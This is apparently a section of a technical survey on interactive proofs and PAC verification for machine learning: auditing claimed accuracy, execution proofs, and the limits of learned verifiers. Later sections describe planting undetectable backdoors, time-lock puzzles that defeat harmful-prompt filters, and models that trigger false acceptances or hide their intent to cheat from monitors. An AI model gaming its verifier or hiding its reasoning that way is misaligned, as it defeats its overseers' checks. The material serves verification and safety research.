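Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, gives the example of a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model with 80% accuracy. The buyer can confirm the 80% with a few hundred fresh examples, but it's much harder to tell whether 80% is good. It may be the best anyone could achieve if the data are noisy, but if they aren't, a simple rule might reach 99%.

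PAC verification deals with this harder question. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard theoretical model of learning from examples.) Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, defined it for a prover who claims that a model is nearly as good as any in a known class. Let L(h) be the probability that model h gives a random example the wrong label, and let Opt be the lowest error rate that the class can achieve. The conditions are:

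- **Completeness:** with an honest prover, the verifier ends up with a model h for which L(h) ≤ Opt + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Soundness:** with any prover, the verifier either rejects or ends up with such a model, with probability at least 1 − δ.

If the verifier knows that some model in the class is almost perfect, it only has to test the model the prover offers. Otherwise, the prover has to show that no model in the class does much better.

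Suppose every model in the class approves loan applicants whose credit score reaches some cut-off, and the seller recommends 500. The seller claims that 15% of all applicants score below 500 but would repay, and that another 15% score 500 or more but would default. The buyer can check both figures with a modest sample. A cut-off above 500 rejects everyone in the first group, and a cut-off of 500 or below approves everyone in the second, so every cut-off is wrong about at least 15% of applicants. The seller's cut-off is wrong about 30%, which is at most twice the lowest error rate any cut-off could achieve.

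### How much data the buyer saves

Now suppose there are d regions, each with its own cut-off. Learning good cut-offs takes a number of labelled examples proportional to d. Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol checks the cut-offs with about √d labelled examples and guarantees an error rate of at most 2·Opt + ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 10,000 regions would take about 100 examples to check, compared with 10,000 to learn.

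The seller states how often each kind of mistake occurs in each region, and the buyer tests whether a fresh sample fits those frequencies. The test needs few examples because it can look for repeats. Among 23 people, there is an even chance that two share a birthday, despite 365 possible days. Likewise, if some mistakes are more common than the seller stated, they will repeat too often in the sample. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification in general is closely related to this kind of test. The buyer needs the seller's figures because estimating the best achievable error rate without them takes about d examples.

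The saving isn't always available. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a class in which every model labels exactly half of the possible inputs 0. If the right label is always 1, the best model mislabels the half of the inputs that occur least often. To confirm that a proposed model does this, the verifier needs about as many examples as a learner would, whatever the prover sends.

Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that for any class of VC dimension d (the measure of flexibility used in the theory of learned verifiers), the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples. Learning takes about d/ε², so even in favourable cases a prover can at best reduce the dependence on d to √d. In the hard case, d inputs have labels that are either fair coin flips or slightly biased. A dishonest prover can claim that the labels are noise and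 that no model beats guessing, and the verifier needs on the order of √d/ε² examples to detect the bias.

For one class of models, which label a number as 1 if it falls in any of d intervals, Mutreja and Shafer's protocol needs about √d/ε^2.5 examples and removes the factor of two from the guarantee. Ignoring constants, the protocol needs fewer examples than learning only when d is larger than 1/ε, which is 100 when ε is 1%.

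Most training methods in use come with no proof that their results are near the best in any class. Mutreja and Shafer therefore also define verification relative to a particular algorithm, which guarantees the buyer that the model is at most ε worse than what that algorithm would produce on average. They give a protocol for algorithms that use the data only through averages, such as the share of patients over 60 who relapsed. The protocol saves examples when the criteria behind these averages together divide the population into few enough groups.

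### Hiding known answers among the questions

A prover can also let the verifier work with a kind of data that is easier to collect. In another of Goldwasser and colleagues' protocols, the verifier has only random labelled examples, while the prover can get the label of any input it chooses, for instance by running a new experiment.

The protocol uses Fourier analysis. Any yes-or-no function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. If only a few parities have nonzero weights, a learner that chooses its own inputs can find those parities efficiently. Researchers believe that finding them from random, noisy examples alone is very hard.

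The verifier runs the efficient algorithm and asks the prover for the labels it needs. Its requests include some inputs whose labels it already knows, and the prover can't tell which. If the prover gave false labels for 10% of the inputs and the verifier knew 50 of the labels, the prover would escape detection about 0.5% of the time. Once the verifier knows which parities matter, it estimates their weights from its own examples.

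In this protocol, the verifier needs more examples as n grows. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) removes that dependence, so the number of examples depends only on how many parities the verifier wants to find and how accurately. The paper also gives a protocol for functions that depend on only k of the n bits. That protocol uses on the order of 2^k examples, or about 1,000 for k = 10, regardless of n. These guarantees assume that every input is equally likely, which is rarely true of real data, and the functions are much simpler than a language model.

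### Auditing a claimed score

A regulator may only want to know whether a model is as accurate as its owner claims, not whether a better model exists. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) presents protocols for proving such a claim to an auditor. The claimed accuracy doesn't have to be high, so an owner could also prove that a model is 60% accurate.

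The auditor should accept if the true rate is within ε_c of the claimed one and reject if it is more than ε_f away. Either verdict is acceptable in between. The difference g = ε_f − ε_c is the tolerance gap. For example, if ε_c is 0.01 and ε_f is 0.03, then g is 0.02. The auditor should then accept a claim of 95% if the true rate is between 94% and 96%, and reject it if the true rate is below 92% or above 98%.

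Working alone, the auditor would have to score on the order of 1/g² outputs, which is 2,500. With the owner's help, about 1/g, or 50, are enough. The simplest version works as follows:

1. The auditor draws about 1/g² fresh questions and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner runs the model on all of them, scores each answer as right or wrong, and returns the scores.
3. The auditor checks that the average score is close to the claim.
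4. The auditor picks about 1/g of the answers at random, scores them independently, and rejects if any score differs from the owner's.

Suppose the model is 91% accurate, so about 225 of the 2,500 answers are wrong. To report 95%, the owner has to mark 100 of these as right, which makes 4% of the list false. Fifty spot checks have a 13% chance of missing every false score, and a hundred have a 1.7% chance. An owner who falsifies fewer scores is harder to catch but also moves the average less, which is why the number of checks depends on g.

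The round figures leave out large constants. With the constants in Couteau and colleagues' proof, the audit takes about 50,000 questions to keep the chance of a wrong verdict below one in three, and the auditor has to score about 360 of them. Repeating the audit lowers that chance further. Couteau and colleagues also prove that the auditor must always score at least on the order of 1/g outputs, and that the two parties together must score at least on the order of 1/g².

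Many other claims have the same form, including the share of harmful outputs and the average usefulness rating. To compare a model's approval rates for two groups of people, the auditor checks four such figures: the size of each group and, for each group, the share of all cases that are approvals of its members. If a group is small, these figures need much tighter tolerances, so the audit takes more work.

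### Why the auditor still needs fresh questions

The owner can take over most of the scoring but not the sampling. Suppose the owner claims 95% accuracy for a model that is right on every routine question and wrong on every unusual one. If 6% of users' questions are unusual, the model is 94% accurate and the auditor should accept the claim. If 9% are unusual, it is 91% accurate and the auditor should reject the claim. The model answers each question the same way in both cases, and only the mix of questions differs.

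A dishonest owner in the second case can behave exactly as an honest owner would in the first, so the auditor's own sample is the only trustworthy evidence about the mix. Fifty questions would contain about three unusual ones in the first case and four or five in the second, which is too small a difference to detect reliably. A sample of 2,500 would contain about 150 in the first case and 225 in the second, which is a large enough difference. Couteau and colleagues use this argument to prove that the auditor needs on the order of 1/g² fresh samples, however long the conversation with the owner lasts.

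The proof assumes that the rates are not close to 0% or 100%. If an owner claims that a model never produces harmful outputs, the auditor can score 150 random outputs and accept the claim only if none is harmful. If more than 2% of the model's outputs are harmful, it has less than a 5% chance of passing.

Sampling takes less work when the test questions are artificial. If a public program turns random numbers into questions, both parties can recreate any question from its number, and the auditor has to generate only the 50 it scores. The random numbers can come from a lottery draw held after the owner has fixed the model. Any number of auditors can then reuse the owner's 2,500 scores.

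However, the certificate then covers only the generated questions, and Couteau and colleagues' protocols don't check how realistic those questions are. Suppose the probability of any event differs by at most one percentage point between generated and real questions. Then a claim about all users shifts by at most one point, but their bound allows the rate within a group that makes up 5% of the generated data to shift by as much as 50 points.

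The table compares the costs for g = 0.02, ignoring constants. Its last two rows concern parties who disagree about some scores.

| Audit | Questions the auditor draws or generates | Outputs the auditor scores | Outputs the owner scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor alone, real questions | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| With the owner, real questions | 2,500 | 50 | 2,500 |
| With the owner, generated questions | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
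| With the owner, real questions, 0.5% disagreement | 10,000 | 200 | 10,000 |
| More than 1% disagreement | No protocol works | – | – |

### When the auditor and the owner score differently

Two people, or two models acting as judges, may disagree about whether an output is harmful. The simple protocol would then reject an honest owner at the first disagreement. Couteau and colleagues therefore let the parties' scores, each between 0 and 1, differ by any amount on a share ρ of outputs and by at most γ on the rest. The average disagreement is then at most

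κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ.

Disagreement can make an honest claim look wrong by up to κ and a false one look better by the same amount, so the usable gap shrinks from g to η = g − 2κ. The owner now scores about 1/η² outputs, and the auditor scores about g/η².

With yes-or-no scores, γ is zero. If g is 0.02 and the parties disagree on 0.5% of outputs, η is 0.01, which gives the values 10,000 and 200 in the table. The auditor now counts mismatches instead of rejecting at the first one. An honest owner produces mismatches in at most about 0.5% of checks, while a false claim produces them in at least about 1.5%, so the auditor rejects if the mismatch rate is above 1%.

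The protocol forces a false claim to produce that many mismatches by narrowing down the owner's total, much as the debaters narrowed 1,024 clauses to one. The auditor secretly picks an answer. The owner splits the total into one score for each half of the answers, the auditor reveals which half contains the chosen answer, and they repeat this until a single claimed score remains. Because the owner must state both scores before learning which half the auditor will follow, it can't move the false scores into the other half.

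For graded scores, a difference of 0.2 counts as a mismatch 20% of the time. A variant that ignores differences up to γ saves the auditor work when two judges nearly always give similar but not identical scores. If the scores always differ by at most 0.1 and η is 0.01, the variant reduces the auditor's work from about 2,100 scores to 100, again ignoring constants.

The protocol works only when g is greater than 2κ. For yes-or-no scores, no protocol can work when g is below 2κ. Suppose g is 0.02 and the parties may disagree on 2% of outputs. The auditor fails a certain 2% of outputs, called A, and passes another 2%, called B. In one case, the owner's scoring rule passes both A and B, and the model's score under that rule is 95%. In the other, the rule fails both, and the score is 91%. The parties disagree on only 2% of outputs in each case. If a dishonest owner in the second case answers as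 though it were the first, the auditor sees the same thing in both cases, and no amount of checking can tell them apart. For graded scores, nobody knows whether a protocol exists when g is in a narrow range just below 2κ.

This restriction is severe for human and model judges. In the experiment with rubric graders, the stronger model agreed with a reference panel on 92% of judgments. Two parties who disagreed on 8% of outputs would need a tolerance gap of more than 16 percentage points, so their audit could not reliably reject a claimed score of 95% for a model that scored 80%. The protocol also certifies the average under the *owner's* scoring rule and relies on a limit on disagreement that someone has to establish separately.

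A concurrent paper by Amit, Rothblum and Goldwasser, *Interactive Proofs with Noisy Data* (2026), studies random errors instead. The prover and the verifier each see a noisy copy of the input, and looking at the same item again gives the same wrong value. According to Couteau and colleagues' summary, proofs exist for every problem in NC, the class of problems that many parallel processors can solve very quickly, if the honest prover has clean data and the noise rate is known. In the other settings the paper studies, some problems even in a smaller class, NC¹, have no such proof under a standard cryptographic assumption. These results cover far more kinds of claim than averages. But random noise is a poor description of a judge with a consistent bias, and Couteau and colleagues' model allows for such bias.

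### Proofs that a model produced an output

In cryptographic proofs of model execution, the owner instead publishes a commitment to the model's weights, like the locked boxes in the graph-colouring protocol, and later proves that the committed model produces a certain output from a certain input. In a zero-knowledge version, the user learns nothing else about the weights. A customer can use such a proof to confirm that a provider ran the model they paid for and not a cheaper one.

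The proof shows that the model's computation was carried out correctly, not that the answer is true. If a model wrongly gives 51 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the proof shows only that the model output 51. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a proof of correct execution also can't detect skewed training data, and that a correctly executed training run can still produce a poor model. An owner can prove that a committed model scored 95% on a benchmark, but this doesn't show how the model would do on users' questions, especially if the owner chose the benchmark or trained on it.

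Execution proofs could still strengthen an audit. Couteau and colleagues assume that the owner can't change the model after learning the audit questions. A commitment to the weights could enforce this, because an owner who secretly used a better model for the audit couldn't prove that its outputs came from those weights.

Such proofs take a lot of computation, partly because most methods must translate a network's decimal arithmetic into exact arithmetic on whole numbers. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove a complete run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The largest models are many times bigger. At 15 minutes each, proving the 50 outputs that an auditor checks would take about half a day, and proving all 2,500 would take 26 days.

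## Where do the guarantees fail for learned components?

An execution proof can show that a verifier ran exactly as its developer published it, but not that its verdicts are right. For a trained verifier, their correctness depends on several assumptions that a hand-written algorithm can satisfy but a neural network often doesn't.

### Soundness against every prover

Soundness must hold against every possible prover, but a developer can test a trained verifier only on the available answers and attacks. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that model judges accept many wrong answers even when nobody is trying to fool them.

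Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of the programs and models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Most model judges lean towards accepting answers. On one set of competition maths problems, Cai and colleagues found that a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. One exception is the model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones on other test data.

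In *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small judge models, the three best judges made roughly 60–65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models on Olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. Small models judged correct proofs about as well as large ones, but accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often on average. Sometimes a small model repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, and sometimes it supplied a missing argument itself and credited the proof with it.

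Nobody had written those proofs to deceive a judge, but Zhao and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi include, gave judges responses that contained no solution at all. On average, OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0% of them, GPT-4o 14.6%, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and Llama-3-70B 80.6%. All four models are now old, but size alone is a poor defence, because larger judges in the study were not reliably safer.

Li, Wu and Liu retrained the judge on the attacks that had fooled it, then trained another model against the improved judge. Over ten runs, the average number of false acceptances fell from 655 to 42, and training no longer collapsed. But a new search found other attacks that worked against the retrained judge between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

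Naik and colleagues varied the check instead. Their system runs 12 checks on each proof. Five use the same general grading instructions, and the other seven each use a specialised set, such as one for finding misused theorems. The system accepts a proof if at least eight checks approve. One small model's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2% on one dataset.

Where answers have a fixed form, a symbolic program can do better. The strict checker in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) made no false acceptances on 400 maths responses, so the usual 95% upper bound on its false-acceptance rate is 0.75%. But of the responses it rejected and GPT-5.5 accepted, about 68% were either correct answers that the program couldn't read or match, or cases with a faulty answer key. Such a program also can't judge an essay or an informal proof, and formalising the proof first brings back the specification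 gap.

### A verifier that someone else trained

The definition of an interactive proof assumes that the user can trust the verifier. If the verifier is a short algorithm, the user can check it by reading the code. But few users could train a large learned verifier themselves, so they may have to buy one, possibly from a company that also sells provers.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can exploit this. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change a model's output by altering the input slightly. They gave two kinds of construction:

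- **When the user can only query the model:** a trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This relies on digital signatures, codes that only a key holder can produce but anyone can check.
- **When the user can also see the weights and the training data:** for certain networks with one hidden layer, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored network from an honest one. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Detecting this would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

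Suppose a company buys a verifier and finds that it makes no mistakes on a million test claims. If the seller planted a backdoor that lets the seller get any false claim accepted, the worst-case soundness error over all provers is still 100%, and the tests would not reveal it.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to deep networks and removed the limit on the tester's computing power. Their theorem applies when the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers. Every such network contains pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs. Nobody can find these pairs efficiently if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, but the dishonest trainer chooses the matrix so as to know some of them.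 If the matrix compresses inputs by a factor of 10,000, then, ignoring logarithmic factors, any test would flag a tampered network at most about one percentage point more often than an honest one. In a verifier, such a pair could consist of a valid proof and a meaningless message that gets almost the same score.

Some hidden flaws lack this protection. An attacker who doesn't control the training run may still be able to slip mislabelled examples into the data, so that the model learns to react to a secret pattern. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a pattern planted only through labels can't be both easy to install and infeasible to recover, because a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the pattern too. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every backdoor that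 worked for the attacker was also recoverable. But the defender needs examples of the pattern, and an attacker can make those very rare.

One defence is for the buyer to check the training by supplying the random numbers and requiring a proof that the seller used them correctly. This works if the buyer has specified the training method and is paying only for computation, but it is much harder if the buyer is also paying for the seller's expertise. Further training by the buyer may not help, because signature-based backdoors can survive it, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed in the 2022 paper.

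In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) took the different approach of removing a backdoor without looking for it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose, for example, that the right answer for each input x from 0 to 99 is the last two digits of 7x, and a dishonest trainer has made the model wrong on five inputs of its choice, including 20. To find the answer for 20, the user picks a random number, say 61, and asks the model about 20 + 61 = 81 and about 61. The model answers 67 and 27, and the difference, 40, is the right answer for 20. Each question on its own is equally likely to be any of the 100 inputs, so the chance that the model gets either one wrong is at most 10%, whichever five inputs the trainer chose. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the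 majority answer.

The method works because the right answers have a known structure, in this case a straight line. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for data whose correct labels are close to linear functions, polynomials, or functions with a few dominant Fourier components, such as shallow decision trees. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights or any assumption about the model that the user can't test. It guarantees that the answers are essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, and that their average accuracy is good. Nobody has shown that the correct answers to "does this program meet its specification?" have such a structure, so the method doesn't yet protect the verifiers that people would most like to train.

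### A verifier weaker than the prover

Interactive proofs let a weak verifier check a powerful prover, but a small, trusted model may not be able to guard a large one by filtering its inputs and outputs. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no such filter can work for every model, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

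Their main theorem uses time-lock puzzles. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computation that extra processors can't speed up. The theorem shows that, for any varied source of innocent prompts, one can construct a language model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell apart from the innocent ones. Each harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve and act on, but the filter does not.

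Other versions cover stronger filters. In the table, "efficient" means running in polynomial time.

| What the filter checks | Filters covered | Extra condition | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much faster than the model | None | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompts | Any efficient filter | The model and the attacker share a secret key | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
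| Prompts | Any efficient filter | The model has a public key that the attacker uses | Public-key encryption exists |
| Outputs | Any efficient filter, even one slower than the model | Nobody can measure harm directly at the time | Time-lock puzzles exist |

The theorem doesn't contradict the theory of interactive proofs, because a filter has a harder task than a verifier. A verifier can reject any claim that lacks a convincing proof, but a filter has to let innocent prompts through even though ordinary users don't attach proofs of their innocence. A guard model that could require evidence would have an easier task, at least where evidence exists, but for outputs it often doesn't. Ball and colleagues describe a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. There may be no short proof that a plan has no harmful consequences.

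Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They argue that an outside body can't see how a model works, so its filter has to be reliable for all models, and one counterexample is enough to rule that out. This is a sound argument against a universal guarantee, but it doesn't settle whether a filter works for a particular model trained in the ordinary way.

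The peer-reviewed version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), concludes that auditors should have access to a model's internals, including its weights. That would remove the restriction the theorems depend on, but the research on backdoors shows that it may not be enough, because an efficient tester who has every weight still cannot find some flaws. The main theorem also doesn't apply to a filter that gets as much computing time as the model. Such a filter is more expensive to run, and if it is as capable as the model it guards, there has to be a reason to trust it more than the model.

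### Provers and verifiers with the same errors

The theorems hold whatever the prover does, even if its errors are correlated with the verifier's. Measurements of a trained verifier are valid only if the two sets of errors are independent or the verifier is tested with the same prover it will face in use.

Suppose a prover is wrong on 10% of questions and a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers from other models. If the verifier catches the prover's mistakes just as often, it accepts a wrong answer on 1% of questions. If it instead shares the misconceptions behind half of the prover's wrong answers, and accepts all of those and 10% of the rest, it accepts a wrong answer on 5.5% of questions. Testing the verifier on other models' mistakes would show the same 10% acceptance rate in both cases.

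Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues, cited by Kohli, compared more than 350 models and found that, on some benchmarks, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A verifier built from the prover's own model is likely to share even more of its errors. Model judges also tend to favour answers they wrote themselves, according to a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues cited in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. This preference might come from a familiar style rather than shared mistakes, but either way the judge can choose the worse answer.

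Adding more judges helps only a little. Kohli's panel of nine models was equivalent to only about two independent voters, and its best single member did about as well as the panel or better on every dataset. On one dataset, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. More sophisticated voting rules, including some tuned with the correct answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters.

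Checks that don't rely on a language model are more independent of the prover's errors. There is no reason to expect a program that runs the prover's code, a proof kernel, or a person with the original records to share a language model's misconceptions. Training on correct labels also helps, since a verifier can learn to reject mistakes it would otherwise have made itself. Without independent checks or correct labels, the prover and verifier still share errors, and asking the verifier again is limited by the same blind spots.

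### When acceptance becomes the reward

Prover-verifier training rewards the prover when the verifier accepts its claim, on the assumption that most claims a good verifier accepts are true. How well this works depends more on whether the prover can learn to cause the verifier's errors than on how often the verifier errs.

Let c be the share of right answers that the verifier rejects and s the share of wrong ones that it accepts. If its errors are random, then in the simplest analysis the learning signal shrinks by a factor of

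J = 1 − c − s.

The prover improves if J is positive, learns nothing if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. The condition for improvement, c + s < 1, also defines a valid proof system, although c and s are averages here rather than worst cases. Random errors can do surprisingly little damage. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on a maths test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed with only 30% reversed, so J alone doesn't determine whether the prover improves.

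Verifier errors that the prover can trigger are far more dangerous than random ones. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular word. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. When a similar loophole worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. A verifier that rarely makes mistakes at the start of training can therefore be worse to train against than one that makes frequent random mistakes.

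Penalising visible cheating can also make cheating harder to detect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model with a penalty for written reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model could avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it. It learned to hide its intent and kept cheating, so anyone who judged it by its reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement.

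The simplest remedy is to leave a model's reasoning unscored. A prover-verifier game can't do this for the prover's message, because the game works by scoring that message. But it can give the prover private working space that never affects the reward, as the design with a separate solver and translator does. Developers could then read the working for signs of cheating, as long as they don't base the reward on what they find.

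Using a fully reliable checker for some of the training also helps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one at every tenth step let the model learn slowly instead of stalling. Preventing collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the word that triggered the false acceptance. For most tasks that need a learned verifier, nobody has a fully reliable checker to use that often.

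These findings come from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model with such rewards, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters.

### New inputs and missing labels

Hammond and Adam-Day assume that the verifier learns from correctly labelled examples drawn from the distribution it will face. Kirchner and colleagues also had the right answer to every problem, and left training without complete labels to future work. Correct labels and representative examples both become harder to obtain as provers improve.

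A verifier's inputs change whenever its prover does. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, Zhou and colleagues tested a verifier without an answer key on solutions from generators of different strengths. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from weak generators but only 17% of those from strong ones. It also rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A single error rate measured before training could therefore be badly out of date by the end. Gupta and Joshi caution that the experiment didn't involve reinforcement learning, and that nobody has directly measured how far a verifier's errors shift during it. They recommend measuring both kinds of error on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

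Letting the verifier abstain is another partial answer. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that looks up more information when it is unsure of a factual answer and gives no verdict if it is still unsure. The method uses labelled examples to set the judge's thresholds so that, with high probability, the error rate among the verdicts it gives stays below a chosen limit. Such guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled examples. If a prover learns to give wrong answers that the judge confidently accepts, the distribution changes and the guarantee no longer applies.

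Renewing the guarantee requires new labels, and few people can supply them for the hardest problems. Some existing labels are also wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite estimates of an error rate of about 20% in PRM800K, a well-known collection of graded maths steps.

Some researchers use the model's own majority answer as the label. In an experiment by Zuo and colleagues, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong majority and so correctly went unrewarded. The rewards may become less accurate as training continues. In a longer run by He and colleagues, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising because the model's answers increasingly matched one another.

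A small amount of outside checking can prevent much of this. When Chen and colleagues required a Lean proof of the majority answer before rewarding it, one model averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on true labels. Wang and colleagues prevented collapse by obtaining labels for a carefully chosen 20% of the problems, but labelling a random 20% did not work.

Such savings are limited when measuring how good a model is. Kohli cites a theorem by Dorner and colleagues showing that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of true labels required, however cleverly one corrects for its bias. If an evaluation would need 1,000 expert verdicts without the judge, it still needs at least 500 with it.

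| Assumption | How it fails | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier resists every prover | Tests cover only known attacks, and new searches find others | Retrain on successful attacks, vary the checks, use symbolic programs where answers have a fixed form |
| The verifier is trustworthy | Its trainer can plant a flaw that no efficient test detects | Control the training and its random numbers; remove flaws without finding them if the right answers have a known structure |
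| A weaker checker is enough | For some models, no much faster filter can recognise harmful prompts | Demand proof where it exists, give the checker more computing time, inspect the model's internals |
| The two parties err independently | Similar models make the same mistakes and prefer their own work | Run the code, use a proof kernel, or consult people with independent records |
| Rewarding acceptance rewards truth | The prover learns to trigger false acceptances or to hide its shortcuts | Keep private reasoning out of the reward and use a reliable checker often |
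| The inputs stay the same and labels are available | Stronger provers make different mistakes, and fewer people can label them | Measure errors on current outputs, let the verifier abstain, spend expert labels on selected cases |
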